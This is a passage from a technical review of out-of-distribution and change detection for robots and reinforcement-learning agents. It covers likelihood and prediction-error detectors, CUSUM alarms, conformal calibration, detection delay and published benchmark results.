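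Another explanation is that typical images need not resemble the single most likely image. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) illustrates this with a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. If its pixel values followed this distribution, an image exactly at the centre would have a surprisal 1,536 nats lower than a typical sample, yet the distribution would almost never produce it.

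This suggests flagging unusually low surprisal as well as unusually high surprisal. Given enough steps, this test would detect the case in the third row of the table, but not the one in the fourth. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise the same objection, that changes in entropy and KL divergence can cancel, so very different data can have a normal average likelihood.

Other researchers blame the models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that normalizing flows, which are networks that can calculate the exact likelihood of an image, learn how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. These relations are much the same in many kinds of picture. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, likewise attribute the failures to models that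 have not learned the training distribution accurately. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised version of the typicality test worked well on the usual image datasets, so poor detection by raw likelihood does not by itself prove that a model is badly calibrated.

The entropy and poor-fit explanations are compatible. Entropy explains the direction of the effect, but it can decide the outcome only if the KL divergence is fairly small. If no house number could appear in CIFAR-10, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero probability, and both the KL divergence and the surprisal would be infinite. Real models give them a finite surprisal, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

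One repair is to subtract the surprisal under a second, more general model R. The average score on the new data is then

E_Q[log R − log P_φ] = D_KL(Q‖P_φ) − D_KL(Q‖R)

and H(Q) cancels. Researchers have used a model of millions of unrelated images as R, and even an ordinary image-compression program. For a robot, R might be a dynamics model trained on many floors and machines. The score works only if R predicts the new situation reasonably well, so someone has to decide in advance what range of situations it should cover.

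### Training RND on blurred images

RND has no random outcome to predict, so the entropy of the dynamics cannot affect its error. Even so, Choi and Chung (2019) found a similar failure in *Novelty Detection via Blurring*. They trained RND's predictor on CIFAR-10, then tested it on blurred copies of those images and on images of house numbers. Throughout training, the error was lower on both than on the original images. If a robot's lens fogged up, RND's error might therefore fall, wrongly suggesting that the surroundings had become more familiar.

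One repair trains the predictor to copy two fixed random networks. It learns to match the first network's output on sharp training images and the second's on blurred versions of them. At test time, the score is the distance between the predictor's output and the first network's. If a new image resembles the blurred ones, the predictor tends to imitate the second network, so the score is high.

Choi and Chung blur an image by writing it as a weighted sum of simple patterns and removing the patterns with the smallest weights. In their main experiments, they chose how many to remove by testing on images from the unfamiliar datasets. They also tried fixed rules that needed no unfamiliar images. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that each version flagged when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images:

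| Unfamiliar images | RND | Blur tuned on unfamiliar images | Three blur levels, no tuning | Four blur levels, no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.8% | 96.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 76.2% | 95.6% | 82.7% | 95.4% |
| Varied objects (TinyImageNet) | 73.6% | 95.2% | 83.6% | 95.9% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%, so ordinary RND did worse than chance on house numbers. A typicality test applied to RND's error also caught only 0.8% of them. Blurring kept most of its benefit without tuning, although the result could depend heavily on the number of blur levels. When the familiar images came from TinyImageNet and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10, detection was 92.6% with tuning, 74.5% with three untuned levels and 88.0% with four.

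The repair works for images that are simpler in a way its designers anticipated. There is less reason to expect it to work for a robot that senses its joints, because blurring has no obvious equivalent in joint readings. Someone would have to work out which unfamiliar readings RND predicts with too little error.

### Better models and more data

Improving the model does not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional example in which familiar data have mean 0, unfamiliar data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Under the accurate model of the familiar data, which is centred on 0, −2 and 2 are equally surprising, although 2 is far more likely to come from the unfamiliar data. This model's AUROC works out to about 0.86. A model centred far to the left describes the familiar data terribly, but its AUROC is about 0.92 because larger numbers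 are more surprising under it.

They found the same conflict in practice. As they degraded a statistical model of image features, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Larger normalizing flows that fitted their training images better were not consistently better detectors. A diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, also failed badly at detection.

More data can weaken a detector that relies on a model's uncertainty about its weights. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model would have no such uncertainty left, so the detector's measure would fall to zero even for unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection worsened as the training set grew. Their argument concerns classifiers, but a similar problem could affect an ensemble of dynamics models. If enough data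 from dry floors gives all its members the same weights, they will also make the same predictions on ice.

Kim and Yoon's 2026 paper addresses the likelihood problem that Nalisnick and colleagues reported seven years earlier. They first added random noise to the house numbers alone. As the noise grew, the AUROC of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very poor to nearly 1, which supports the entropy explanation. In real use, unfamiliar images aren't labeled in advance, so their method compares each image with a stored bank of training images and adds more noise the less it resembles them. The flow then scores the noisy image.

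This restored the expected ordering on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about equally well when the flow received only the noise and not the image. In that version, all the information about familiarity comes from the comparison with the bank, which relies on a separate network trained on a large, general image collection. The result is good evidence that entropy controls likelihood, but it does not show that likelihood can detect unfamiliar images without such help.

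### What can be guaranteed

Average surprisal must rise if the model matched the training dynamics, the new dynamics are at least as noisy as the old, and the two differ in some variable that the model predicts, in a place the policy visits. If the model was exact, the increase is at least the KL divergence between the new dynamics and the old, averaged over the robot's steps. Both claims assume that the robot does not also move to less noisy places.

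A simulator with constant noise can satisfy these conditions. If heavier gravity shifts every landing point by 2 cm without changing the scatter, and the model was accurate before the shift, the average squared error rises by exactly 4 cm². If the model was inaccurate, a shift can reduce its error. For example, if the model always predicted steps 2 cm too short, a change that shortened every step by 2 cm would lower its error.

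*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection* claims a guarantee without stating such conditions. Its detector sorts the model's errors from the training environment and picks a threshold from the list. According to the paper, this ensures a detection rate of 1 − δ for a chosen δ. With a single model and δ = 0.05, the threshold is lower than 95% of the training errors. The detector will catch at least 95% of shifted transitions if their errors are no smaller than those in training, which is the claim in question. The same threshold also flags about 95% of familiar transitions.

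The paper acknowledges that false alarms are frequent and reduces them by using five models and raising an alarm only when the prediction errors of all five exceed the threshold. This stricter rule can also lower the detection rate, so the original bound no longer follows. An engineer can use errors from the training environment to estimate how often the alarm will go off there, but not how large the errors will be after an unknown change.

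Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which new distributions matter. For any detector that accepts 95% of training data, a new distribution might produce only observations of the kind that the detector accepts. The detector would then flag 5% of familiar observations and none of the new ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, also prove several impossibility theorems, but note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examined which assumptions make detection possible for a learner that trains only on familiar data. They distinguish between detectors that succeed with enough data and those for which one sample size,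 fixed in advance, suffices for every case:

| Assumption | Possible with enough data? | Sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new data never overlap | Not always | Not always |
| A gap of known minimum size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
| They never overlap, and one of them has a suitably smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has limited size |
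| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no holes or dents) | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the familiar data have a density | Yes | No |

The simplest detector relies on a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar observations. If every unfamiliar observation is more than τ away from every familiar one, the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. With more examples, it wrongly flags fewer familiar observations. Without a known gap, infinitely many boundaries can fit a finite set of examples, and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

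Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to reach a related conclusion. The probability that an observation x is unfamiliar depends on p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x), and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. Someone who expects a worn motor or a flipped sensor can simulate it and estimate the numerator. But examples of one kind of change may not help with another. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

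Many changes in dynamics violate the no-overlap assumption. A foot could easily land half a unit ahead of its predicted position on either the gravel or the rubber mat, so no rule based on a single step can separate the two surfaces without mistakes. A run of steps contains more information. Over 100 independent steps, the average landing point would usually be within 0.2 units of the prediction on gravel but close to 0.5 units ahead of it on the mat, even though the average surprisal is lower there.

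## Turning a stream of errors into an alarm

A monitor on the walking robot produces a new error 40 times a second. An engineer usually sets the alarm threshold by running the robot on familiar ground, recording the errors and choosing a value that few of them exceed. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm when a new error, or a running summary of recent ones, exceeds the threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones.

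### The arithmetic of false alarms

A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal errors will raise about 10 false alarms in a normal run of 1,000 steps, which takes the robot 25 seconds. If the errors are independent from step to step, the chance of a run with no false alarm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run to 5%, the rate per step, p, has to satisfy

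1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.00005, or one step in 20,000. The engineer needs far more than 20,000 normal steps to estimate such a threshold, because that many steps contain only about one error above it. Even then, the robot will have a false alarm about every eight minutes.

Real errors are correlated. If the robot treads on a pebble, its errors may stay high for several steps. Suppose the errors above the 99th percentile come in bursts of ten. A normal run still has ten of them on average, but it averages only one burst, and about 37% of runs have none. The 5% target then allows a rate per step about ten times higher than before. But correlation makes the threshold harder to estimate, because 20,000 steps from 20 runs contain much less information than 20,000 independent steps.

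Shifts may also be rare. Suppose 1% of runs involve a shift, and the monitor detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are shifted and produce 95 correct alarms, while the other 9,900 produce 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Detecting every shift would raise this to just 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 66%. Tests often use equal numbers of normal and shifted runs, which hides the problem because 95% of the same monitor's alarms would then be correct.

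### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Averaging recent errors reduces the effect of isolated spikes but delays the response to a real change. A plain average over the last 50 steps takes 25 steps to show half of a sudden rise.

The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give the version that looks for increases:

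g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Here e_t is the error at step t, ν is its normal mean and k is the slack, an allowance for small excesses. The total g starts at zero and cannot go below it. The alarm goes off when g reaches a chosen level.

With a normal mean of 1.0, a slack of 0.25 and an alarm level of 5, each step adds the error minus 1.25. Ignoring random fluctuations, the test responds as follows:

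| Error | Effect on the total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.0 | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| Single spike to 3 | Rises by 1.75, then falls by 0.25 a step | Back to 0 after seven steps |
| Lasting rise to 1.2 | Stays at 0 | No alarm |
| Lasting rise to 1.5 | Rises by 0.25 a step | Alarm after 20 steps |
| Lasting rise to 3 | Rises by 1.75 a step | Alarm after three steps |

Unlike CUSUM, a simple threshold of 2 would raise an alarm at the single spike and miss the lasting rise to 1.5. CUSUM can also detect falling errors, like those of the robot that walks from gravel onto a rubber mat, by keeping a second total with the signs reversed.

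*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the central trade-off, which is that a higher alarm level reduces false alarms but increases the average delay in detecting a change. Statisticians often measure false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case average delay when the required run length is very long.

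Lorden's result applies to a version of CUSUM that adds up log Q − log P, where P and Q are the probabilities of each observation before and after the change. An alarm level of log 20,000, or 9.9 nats, gives an average run length of at least 20,000 steps. After the change, the total grows at each step by an average of the KL divergence of Q from P. If the robot's landing points move one standard deviation ahead, the divergence is 0.5 nats and the alarm takes about 20 steps. On the rubber mat, where surprisal falls below normal, the divergence is 0.443 nats and the alarm takes about 22 steps. But this version requires the engineer to know Q in advance. A CUSUM of prediction errors does not need Q, but it has no such proof of near-optimal delay and can miss the change to the mat.

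Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied CUSUM to the prediction errors of agents in seven simulated control tasks. With an alarm level of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018, average delays were mostly five to seven steps, but the alarm was also on during roughly 10% of normal steps, which they considered too many for practical use. The short delays are less impressive than they look, because an alarm that went off at random on 10% of steps would take ten steps on average to respond to a change.

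### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the errors. To guarantee the rate for a whole run, the engineer records M normal runs and reduces each to one score, such as its largest error. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, give the rule. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the k-th smallest of the M scores, where

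k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 50 runs and δ = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new normal run comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, but the steps within a run can be correlated. An alarm at any step means the run's largest error exceeded the threshold, so the guarantee covers the whole run. Agia and colleagues use a different score, a running total of how much the policy's planned actions change from one decision to the next. The total never falls, so its final value is also its largest.

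A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the threshold would have to be higher than any recorded score. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as both Agia and colleagues and *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) point out. With 50 runs and the threshold above, about 28% of calibration sets would give an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% would give one above 10%. The 2022 paper offers a stricter procedure that, with high probability, bounds the rate for the engineer's particular calibration set.

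In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a two-armed robot plugging in data-centre cables under a human operator's remote control. They smoothed the errors of a world model over 50 steps and took the maximum for each run. With only seven normal runs for calibration, they aimed to accept 85% of normal runs. Over 32 random splits of the data, the monitor accepted 88% on average, but with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The researchers attribute the mismatch with the target mainly to the small number of normal runs.

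A single threshold may also suit some parts of a run better than others. In Mittag and colleagues' lunar-landing simulation, several detectors tended to give higher scores late in a run even when nothing had changed. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) therefore uses a threshold that varies over time. It averages the scores of normal runs at each step and finds each run's largest deviation from that average. It then uses a high percentile of those deviations to set the threshold's distance from the average. The paper calls its false-alarm level approximate because it takes the percentile without the small correction in the formula for k.

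None of these methods guarantees that the monitor will detect an unknown shift. The ranking argument applies only to new runs from the same source as the calibration runs, so it doesn't cover shifted runs. Conformal calibration limits false alarms even with a useless score. If a monitor gave every run a random number, its false alarms would still be limited to 5%, but it would detect only about 5% of shifts.

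Agia and colleagues therefore do not claim to guarantee that their method will detect failures, or that it will avoid false alarms when the policy succeeds in unfamiliar conditions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also limits its guarantee to familiar data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that the assumption behind the guarantee holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks not used for calibration.

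Calibration data can be unsuitable even when it comes from familiar conditions. When Agia and colleagues calibrated on the human demonstrations used to train their policy, instead of on the policy's own successful runs, false alarms increased significantly. They also excluded runs in which the robot succeeded but behaved unacceptably, for example by damaging a box as it closed the lid, because the monitor would otherwise have treated such behaviour as normal. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware and drifting sensors can make the original threshold unreliable after deployment.

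An engineer could guarantee a detection rate for one shift by calibrating on examples of it. With 50 simulated runs in heavy gravity, the same ranking argument would give a threshold that at least 95% of new runs in that gravity exceed. The guarantee would not cover other shifts, such as ice.

### A detection guarantee from familiar data

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues try to guarantee detection using only data from the training environment. They want to detect changes in the dynamics, as well as states that the agent rarely met in training or whose outcomes are highly random.

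Their detector uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each network receives the states before and after a step, compresses the later state into a short code, and rebuilds the later state from that code and the earlier state. The error is the squared difference between the rebuilt and actual later states. This is a reconstruction error rather than a prediction error, because the network receives the later state before rebuilding it. The networks do not receive the action, but the earlier state normally determines it because the policy is fixed.

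The threshold comes from near the bottom of the sorted training-environment errors, and an alarm requires all five networks' errors to reach it. The method assumes that:

- the agent observes the full state;
- the possible states and actions, and the reward for each state, are the same as in training;
- the calibration set is large and representative of training;
- Gaussian distributions approximate the transitions well enough.

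The list omits a condition the guarantee depends on, that errors do not shrink after a shift. False alarms also remain very common with five networks. With δ = 0.05, even if the five errors were independent, all of them would exceed the threshold on 77% of familiar steps, so nearly every normal run would raise an alarm within three steps.

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated control tasks. For each task, they used 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions, and 500 with altered physical parameters such as gravity or mass. These are the AUROC scores:

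| Task | Unfamiliar or highly random states | Altered parameters | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.770 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.757 |

These results were better than those of four earlier detectors on all four tasks, when averaged over the kinds of shift each detector was designed for. On parameter changes alone, one earlier detector did slightly better on Pendulum and another on CartPole. The experimenters drew the altered values at random from ranges that included the training values, so some "shifted" episodes may have barely differed from normal ones.

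The AUROC results show that the errors contain useful information about shifts, but they do not test the guarantee, because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds and the guarantee concerns the detection rate at one threshold chosen in advance.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the first alarm after it. If the robot falls half a second after its first slip, the monitor has 20 steps to react. The CUSUM alarm takes about that long to detect a lasting rise to 1.5, so it would go off just as the robot hit the ground.

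AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose each run is scored by its largest error, and on ice the error stays normal until the robot falls. The fall produces a huge error, so every icy run scores higher than every normal run and the AUROC is 1, even though the alarm always comes too late to prevent the fall.

A monitor can score well on individual steps and still raise the alarm late. Suppose the robot spends 400 steps on ice. For the first 100, its errors look exactly like normal ones, and for the other 300, they exceed every normal error. The AUROC is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, but a monitor with few false alarms would probably not raise an alarm for the first two and a half seconds.

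Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector with a high AUROC can be slow to detect a change. They introduced nine kinds of change at step 166 of 500-step lunar-landing runs, leaving 334 steps to detect each one. The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, used the prediction errors of an ensemble of dynamics models, and its average delay was 272 steps. When the dynamics changed gradually, its AUROC was 0.869 but its average delay was 326 steps, close to the maximum.

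The long delays came from its threshold, which was the largest error on a held-out set of normal steps. Many errors after a change were higher than normal errors at the same point in a run but stayed below that maximum. A lower threshold would have brought earlier alarms, but one low enough to catch 95% of shifted steps would have flagged 38% of normal steps on average.

The benchmark's average delay combines late alarms with missed changes, because a run with no alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. The other detectors mostly used a high percentile of normal scores as their threshold, which may have made them faster partly by allowing more false alarms. A detector whose alarm was always on would have a delay of zero. A fairer comparison would give every detector the same false-alarm rate per run, then report the delay and the proportion of missed changes separately.

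Some delay comes from the prediction itself, because a prediction 20 steps ahead cannot be checked until those 20 steps have passed. Danesh and Fern found that predicting further ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, but lengthened delays without reducing false alarms overall. Prashant and colleagues likewise report that detection was more accurate but later when their networks compared states two steps apart instead of one.

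## How well prediction-error detectors find shifts

Researchers usually test a detector by altering a simulator partway through a run, while a trained agent keeps acting with frozen weights. They know when the change began, so they can compare the detector's scores before and after it, time the first alarm, and count false alarms. Several detectors do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

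### Distance from sampled predictions

Danesh and Fern wanted predictions that allow for noise. Their recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) learns the range of values that each sensor reading is likely to take next, given the readings so far, and draws samples from that range. An ensemble of five networks draws eight samples each. The anomaly score at step t is the average distance between the 40 samples and the reading f that arrives:

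Aₜ = (1/40) Σᵢ |f − f̂ᵢ|

They tested this score on seven simulated tasks with 4 to 28 sensor readings. Partway through each run, they introduced either a sensor fault, such as a reading stuck at zero, or a change in the dynamics, such as wind, stronger gravity or a weaker motor. They kept these disruptions mild because an immediate fall or crash would have made detection trivial.

In six of the tasks, RIQN's AUROC was 0.98 or higher for sensor faults but 0.78 to 0.84 for changed dynamics, although the changed dynamics generally reduced the agents' reward more. In the seventh task, a two-legged walker, the published AUROC was higher for changed dynamics (0.87) than for sensor faults (0.74). This contradicts the paper's statement that changed dynamics were harder to detect in every task.

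The general pattern likely arises because the effects of many changes in dynamics take time to build up. Some of the sensor faults multiplied a reading by 1.25, making it 25% wrong at the next step. By contrast, some of the gravity changes went from 9.8 to at most 10.5 m/s². For a robot that makes 40 decisions a second, that changes a falling body's speed by less than 2 cm/s per step.

Removing recurrent memory lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 on one task and from 0.87 to 0.80 on another. Using five networks instead of one added 3 to 8 percentage points on every task.

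Haider and colleagues proposed a different score in 2023. Their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) takes the agent's action as an input as well as the state. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next state, and the program draws several samples from each. As Mittag and colleagues write it, the score is the smallest squared error among all the samples:

score = min over m, k of ‖s′ − ŝ⁽ᵐ,ᵏ⁾‖²

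where m numbers the networks and k the samples. Taking the minimum makes the detector tolerant of noise. For the object that lands at position 0 or position 10 with equal probability, a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 5 produces widely spread samples, so with enough of them, one will be close to wherever the object lands.

The same tolerance can make a detector miss a change. If the object started landing at 5, which it never did in training, the smallest error would be no higher than before. The detector could also miss the robot's move from gravel onto a rubber mat, because the new footholds lie well within the range learned on gravel.

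Nasvytis and colleagues report that, in Haider and colleagues' tests, PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all the new tasks with changed dynamics. It tied with RIQN on the tasks Danesh and Fern had designed.

### Correlated noise and DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues objected that earlier tests used independent noise or constant changes such as heavier gravity, and left out correlated errors like those from a dusty lens, which can fail to show up in one-step prediction errors. They also objected that earlier alarms judged each step by itself, but this isn't true of Danesh and Fern's method, which used CUSUM to combine evidence across steps.

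Their own detector, DEXTER, has no dynamics model. It takes the last ten values of each sensor reading and calculates many statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, which is a collection of trees that split the data at random values, then scores how unusual those statistics are. A case is unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. A version called DEXTER+C adds CUSUM, with a threshold chosen to give a false alarm in 1% of normal runs.

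On the noise-only test, where PEDM did no better than chance, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 for one pattern of correlation and 0.83 for the other. Nasvytis and colleagues then added correlated noise to the observations or states of three control tasks. Counting the noise-only tests, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings. The tests suit DEXTER because its statistics include the property that changed. Even so, it scored only 0.51 to 0.56 when noise with one of the two patterns disturbed the state of a simulated robot arm.

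Results were more even on a set of twenty tests that used more conventional changes. These tests changed the strength of the agent's actions, added noise or an offset to them, altered the masses of its body parts, or pushed it with an outside force. Each change came in a minor and a severe form, on two tasks. DEXTER did better on nine of the ten minor changes, and PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe ones, with scores between 0.90 and 1.00. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

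PEDM's alarms were much less consistent than its scores. With CUSUM added, PEDM took one to three steps on average to detect the severe changes to a pole balanced on a cart. On the robot arm, three of the severe changes had an AUROC of 0.95 or more but average detection times above 190 steps. Runs lasted about 200 steps, and an undetected change counted as the full length, so the alarm seldom went off for these changes.

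### What the image adds to the history

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025), Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues tried to remove the threshold that an engineer normally has to choose. They used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. DreamerV2 summarises past observations as a history h and describes the current situation with a code z. It can estimate z from h alone, written p(z | h), or from h and the current image x, written p(z | h, x).

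The KL divergence between these two estimates measures how much the image changed the model's beliefs about the current situation. Zollicoffer and colleagues relate it to Bayesian surprise. A monitor can compute it with fixed weights because, unlike the Bayesian surprise of a learner that revises its model of the world, it doesn't depend on changes to the model.

The alarm compares this divergence with a limit that the same model supplies. With h₀ standing for a blank history, a step counts as normal if

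D_KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)) ≤ D_KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)) − D_KL(p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x))

The right-hand side is how much closer the model gets to its final estimate when it has the image but no history, compared with having no information. The history's prediction must differ from the final estimate by no more than this amount.

One of the test environments contains a door that stops opening even when the agent has the right key. Suppose the code has only two values, "open" and "shut", and the model gives these probabilities to "open" after the agent turns the key:

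| Information used | Door opens as usual | Door stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| History and image | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| History only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Image only | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the door opens, the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.10 bits, below the limit of 0.88 bits, so there is no alarm. When the door stays shut, the left-hand side rises to 3.21 bits, above the same limit, so the alarm goes off. The limit can also become negative, if the image without a history is more misleading than no information. The alarm then goes off whatever the prediction from the history, because a KL divergence is never negative.

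This rule needs no tuning, but engineers can't choose its false-alarm rate. It flagged every observation early in training and became usable only as the model learned to predict from its history. The paper's theoretical argument assumes a fully trained model that makes no errors in the training environment. Under that assumption, familiar steps should satisfy the inequality, but the argument doesn't prove that changed steps will violate it.

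The experimenters trained agents in MiniGrid's small grid worlds, four Atari games and four robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, where the agents also worked from images. They then ran the frozen policies for 300 episodes in each of 41 changed environments. They compared the KL bound with RIQN and with a plain image error, which is the average pixel difference between the image the model predicts from its history and the one it reconstructs after receiving the real image. They had tuned the thresholds for both RIQN and the image error.

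In the unchanged environments, the false-alarm rate was at most 1% for the KL bound and at most 4% for the image error. RIQN's rate averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the control tasks, and was 52% in the grid world. These are probably rates per step, in which case even 1% would be too high for a robot in continuous use. The KL bound's rate may have been low enough, but the tables report it only as 1% or lower.

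The KL score had the highest AUROC, or shared it, in 32 of the 41 changed environments. Its average delays ranged from almost nothing to more than 100 steps. These eight cases show the spread, with each cell giving the average delay in steps and then the AUROC:

| Change | KL bound | Image error | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: invisible cars | ≤0.01; ≥0.99 | 2.3; ≥0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Seaquest: altered gravity | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
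| Walker: high friction | 5.9; ≥0.99 | 2.0; 0.96 | 13.6; 0.72 |
| Humanoid: low friction | 59.8; 0.75 | 17.3; 0.85 | 53.1; 0.55 |
| Walker: light noise | 17.6; 0.57 | 50.9; 0.41 | 2.7; 0.88 |
| Pole on a cart: high damping | 25.0; 0.77 | 94.5; 0.45 | 1.7; 0.52 |
| Quadruped: low damping | 89.8; 0.51 | 49.1; 0.45 | 94.3; 0.43 |
| Quadruped: high damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

Visible changes to a game, such as making cars invisible, were the easiest to detect. The quadruped is the most similar to the walking robot, and no detector's score was useful when the experimenters changed the quadruped's damping (its resistance to motion). The alarms behind the delays of 50 to 113 steps in those rows probably had little to do with the change.

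RIQN's delay of 1.7 steps on the cart is also misleading, because its false-alarm rate on that task reached 68%. But RIQN had the best AUROC in all four tests with light noise. The world model compresses each image into a code, which may discard faint noise before the KL score is computed.

The plain image error gave earlier alarms than the KL bound in all four friction tests, and its false-alarm rate was also about 1% or lower. The KL bound's main advantage is therefore that it needs no tuning. The AUROC figures do not test the limit, because they use only the left-hand side of the inequality. The tables of delays do not separate late alarms from missed changes.

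The rule also worked less well with a different world model. On Freeway, a version that used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, took 3 to 13 steps to detect changes that the DreamerV2 version detected almost immediately.

Another experiment produced false alarms that better statistics would not fix, because a world model trained alongside a policy learns only the parts of the environment that the policy usually visits. The agent had always crossed a small grid world from left to right, so its world model had very little training data showing a door from the far side. The experimenters then disabled the goal. The KL bound mostly flagged the agent's view back through the door, which was part of the original environment, and its accuracy at picking out interactions with the disabled goal was 49%. When they trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose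 to 91%.

### Predicting sixteen steps ahead

Domberg and Schildbach let the world model run 16 steps ahead before checking it. Once the real observations have arrived, the program calculates the average error of the predictions made at step t:

error at t = (1/16) Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|

where i runs from 1 to 16, x̂ is a predicted observation and x is the real one. It calculates a reward error in the same way. A sudden change at first affects only the last term of the latest available average, and it takes 16 steps to reach all of them.

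In the two-legged walker experiment, the smoothed error stayed at or below 2 for the first 500 steps. After the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the error increased each time the walker fell. The heights of the torso and left leg departed from their predicted values, but the horizontal position of the right foot did not. The reward error also rose clearly from a negligible level.

Another agent controlled a robot arm that picks up a ball and holds it at a target. At step 480, the experimenters tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so the same command turned the joint further. The lower arm began to oscillate, and the ball bounced around in the hand. The observation error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

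However, the error had already reached about 1.5 in the first 100 steps, while the undamaged arm was finding and lifting the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would have raised a false alarm then. A threshold that varies with the stage of the task might distinguish the fault from normal movement, but Domberg and Schildbach did not try one.

They also tested a 600-gram quadcopter that flew around the corners of a one-metre square. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden push at step 240, when it rose above 0.5. In the real flight, someone hit the quadcopter with a broomstick at about step 205. The error was larger and more variable throughout this flight because the simulator modelled the aircraft imperfectly, but the blow still caused a clear peak. In both cases, the error returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance.

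These tests show that the error reacts to a brief disturbance on real hardware, which is different from detecting a lasting change. The real quadcopter also had a lasting mismatch with the simulated one. It climbed more slowly, so predictions of its vertical velocity were wrong during the whole flight, but it still followed its route.

Domberg and Schildbach report that most of the changes they tried raised the average error, but some could not be distinguished from noise. In many of those cases, individual readings still showed a clear deviation. Averaging can hide such a deviation. If a robot has 20 readings with a typical error of 0.4, and a damaged joint makes the error on one of them five times larger, the average rises only from 0.40 to 0.48.

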